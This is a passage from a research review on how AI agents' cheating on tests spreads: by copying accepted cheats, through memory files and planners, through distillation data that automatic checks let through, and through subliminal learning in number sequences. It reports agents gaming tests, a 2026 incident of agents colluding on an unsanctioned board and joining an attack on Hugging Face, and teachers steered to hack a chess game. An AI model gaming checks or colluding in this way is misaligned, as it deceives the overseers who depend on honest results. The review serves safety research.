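Vaid also reports that all 3,055 agents on a second problem in the networks followed the rule. The number fits four separate networks, each with 191 agents that were not planted, observed over four rounds (3,056 in total). The result is better evidence that a planted cheater can have no influence on some problems than that cheating does not carry over to new work, because each agent had only one problem and had apparently not cheated on anything earlier. The 30% found on the other problem may therefore not be typical.

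The weights of Vaid's agents never changed, so something in the text they could see must have led them to copy cheating. Starting a new conversation removed most or all of this effect.

Cheating that an agent picks up from other agents is easy to remove from that agent but harder to remove from an organisation that keeps its records. Hu and colleagues found that cheating also spread through written plans and through a memory file that agents consulted in later rounds. When a cheating model acted as planner, honest models often wrote the cheats it proposed. Some models that assigned tasks gave more work to the cheating agent, apparently because its record of passed tests looked good, and this can expose more agents to its cheating.

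Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. No one yet knows whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the remaining spread.

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents under evaluation used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, as Greenblatt reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Some agents cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue. However, Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how strongly their peers influenced them.

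### How cheats enter training data

Cheating can outlast the conversation if developers train a model on what cheating agents wrote. Developers often train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), a method called distillation. They commonly remove mistakes by keeping only the outputs that pass an automatic check. If that check accepts cheats, as Vaid's did, the cheats stay in the training data.

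OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the example solutions for the arithmetic puzzles that Khalifa and colleagues used, and it occasionally cheated when it could not find a correct answer. Cheats entered the training data because the researchers kept every solution that passed the test.

Qwen2.5-7B came to cheat in almost every answer after training on these data. The researchers then removed the cheats, about 1.2% of the examples, and repeated the training. This time the model hardly cheated at any point during reinforcement learning, so the few cheats in the data had caused the later cheating, at least in this model. Removing them also led the model to solve more puzzles correctly than any other remedy the researchers tried.

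A check that accepts cheats can also make them a larger share of the data:

share of cheats in the kept data = cheats ÷ (cheats + honest successes)

Suppose a teacher cheats in 1% of its attempts. If it solves 90% of the problems honestly, cheats make up about 1.1% of the kept data. If it solves only 9% honestly, they make up 10%. As in the chains of agents, the share of cheats increases most on hard problems.

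The share of cheating examples in the training data can matter a lot. Khalifa and colleagues trained three smaller models on sets of 2,000 solutions in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. During reinforcement learning, all three models took longer to start cheating often when the share was only 5%. At that share, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at cheating on about 19% of its answers, compared with roughly half at the higher shares. Llama 3.2-3B eventually reached about 80% whatever the share. Very small shares of bad data can do harm even without reinforcement learning. Another Qwen model's honesty score fell when 1% of its training data was wrong medical advice.

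### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Removing every visible cheat from training data may not stop cheating from spreading. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that seem unrelated to it. For example, a model developed a preference for owls after training on lists of numbers generated by a model with that preference. In their experiments, the preference passed on only if the teacher and student started from the same model.

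A model with two weights, a and b, shows why the starting point matters. Both weights start at zero. The numbers the model writes depend on a + b, and its tendency to cheat depends on a alone. Training a teacher to cheat raises a to 1, which also shifts its numbers by 1. A student with the same starting weights then learns to match those numbers. Gradient training raises a and b equally, to 0.5 each, so the student's tendency to cheat rises half as much as the teacher's did, even though the student was trained only on numbers.

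In a different model, the tendency to cheat might depend on a − b. Training on the same numbers would again raise both weights to 0.5, but their difference would still be zero, so the model would cheat no more than before.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a tendency to cheat can pass from one model to another through number sequences. They used a chess task in which a model can win only by hacking the game, for example by overwriting the positions of the pieces. They altered the activations of a teacher model, Qwen3.6-27B, so that it tried to cheat in almost every game, and then had it write 100,000 number sequences. Three student models trained on these sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games on average, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from teachers that had not been made to cheat tried to cheat in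 at most 7.3% of games.

This is the most direct evidence that dishonest behaviour can spread through unrelated data, but the experiment's conditions made that spread more likely. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each step, which carry much more information than the numbers alone. The original model also already had some tendency to cheat. Dubiński and colleagues do not claim to know how much this kind of transfer matters in commercial training.

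They also tested whether the student and teacher need to share a starting model, using a different trait, skill at counting letters. A student that shared the teacher's starting model improved from 27.3% to 59.8% accuracy after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student from another model family scored 9.5% after training on the skilled teacher's answers and 9.3% after training on answers from a teacher without the skill.

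### When subliminal learning fails

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) found the effect fragile. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, trains a small adapter and leaves the model's original weights fixed. Animal preferences passed on only when the adapter was a suitable size, and not when the researchers trained every weight. The effect also depended on the model's standing instructions. In one test, a student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same instructions as in training and in 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

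Later work contradicts the claim that the effect needs LoRA. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) passed on a preference while training every weight of a small model. They also found that a shared starting model is not strictly necessary, though it helped greatly when students learned from number sequences. In one family of small models, the student's preference exceeded that of every control student in 97% of runs when teacher and student started from the same model, and in 19% of runs when they had different starting weights and a different order of training data. In those successful runs, the typical gain was 35.3 percentage points with the same starting model and 0.8 with different starting weights and data order.

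Tang and colleagues also tested a method in which the student writes the text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. With this method, traits did not consistently spread more when the teacher and student started from the same model. Developers increasingly use this method, so choosing a teacher from another model family may offer less protection than the number experiments suggest. But the study mostly covered small models and animal preferences, which may spread differently from dishonesty.

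The same caution applies to ordinary prose. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) studied faithful paraphrases written by a model with a favourite animal, and reports strong transfer of that preference for two of five animals, weak transfer for two and none for the fifth. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that unsafe behaviour could pass from one agent to another even when the training data had been filtered for safety.

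Even the choice of training data can pass on a trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that starts with existing pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. A model given a biased instruction selects the pairs that best fit its bias, and training on those pairs can make other models more sycophantic or misaligned. This works across different models, so not every hidden influence requires the models to share a starting point.

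### Which steps are still inferred

Experiments have shown that AI agents copy cheats that have been accepted. They have also shown that automatic checks can let cheats into training data, and that some models trained on that data later cheat far more. In one task, a tendency to cheat also passed through number sequences, at least between copies of one model.

Nobody appears to have linked these steps. Vaid considers it an open problem whether an accepted cheat causes lasting misalignment once it enters a shared memory or a training set. The idea that dishonesty would grow from one generation of models to the next is also only an inference. The closest evidence comes from Vo and colleagues, who followed a trait through ten generations of training on number sequences. According to *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (2026), whether the trait appeared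 depended on the context.

A researcher could use the accepted submissions from Vaid's teams to test directly whether cheating spreads through training. The researcher would train one copy of the model on all of them, and a second on the same submissions with the cheats replaced by honest solutions. Both copies would then work alone on new problems with an empty record. If the first copy cheated more, training on the cheats would have changed its weights in a way that made it more likely to cheat, even with no earlier cheats in its context. Repeating the process, with each new copy trained on the previous one's output, would show whether the cheating grew, levelled off or died out over several generations.
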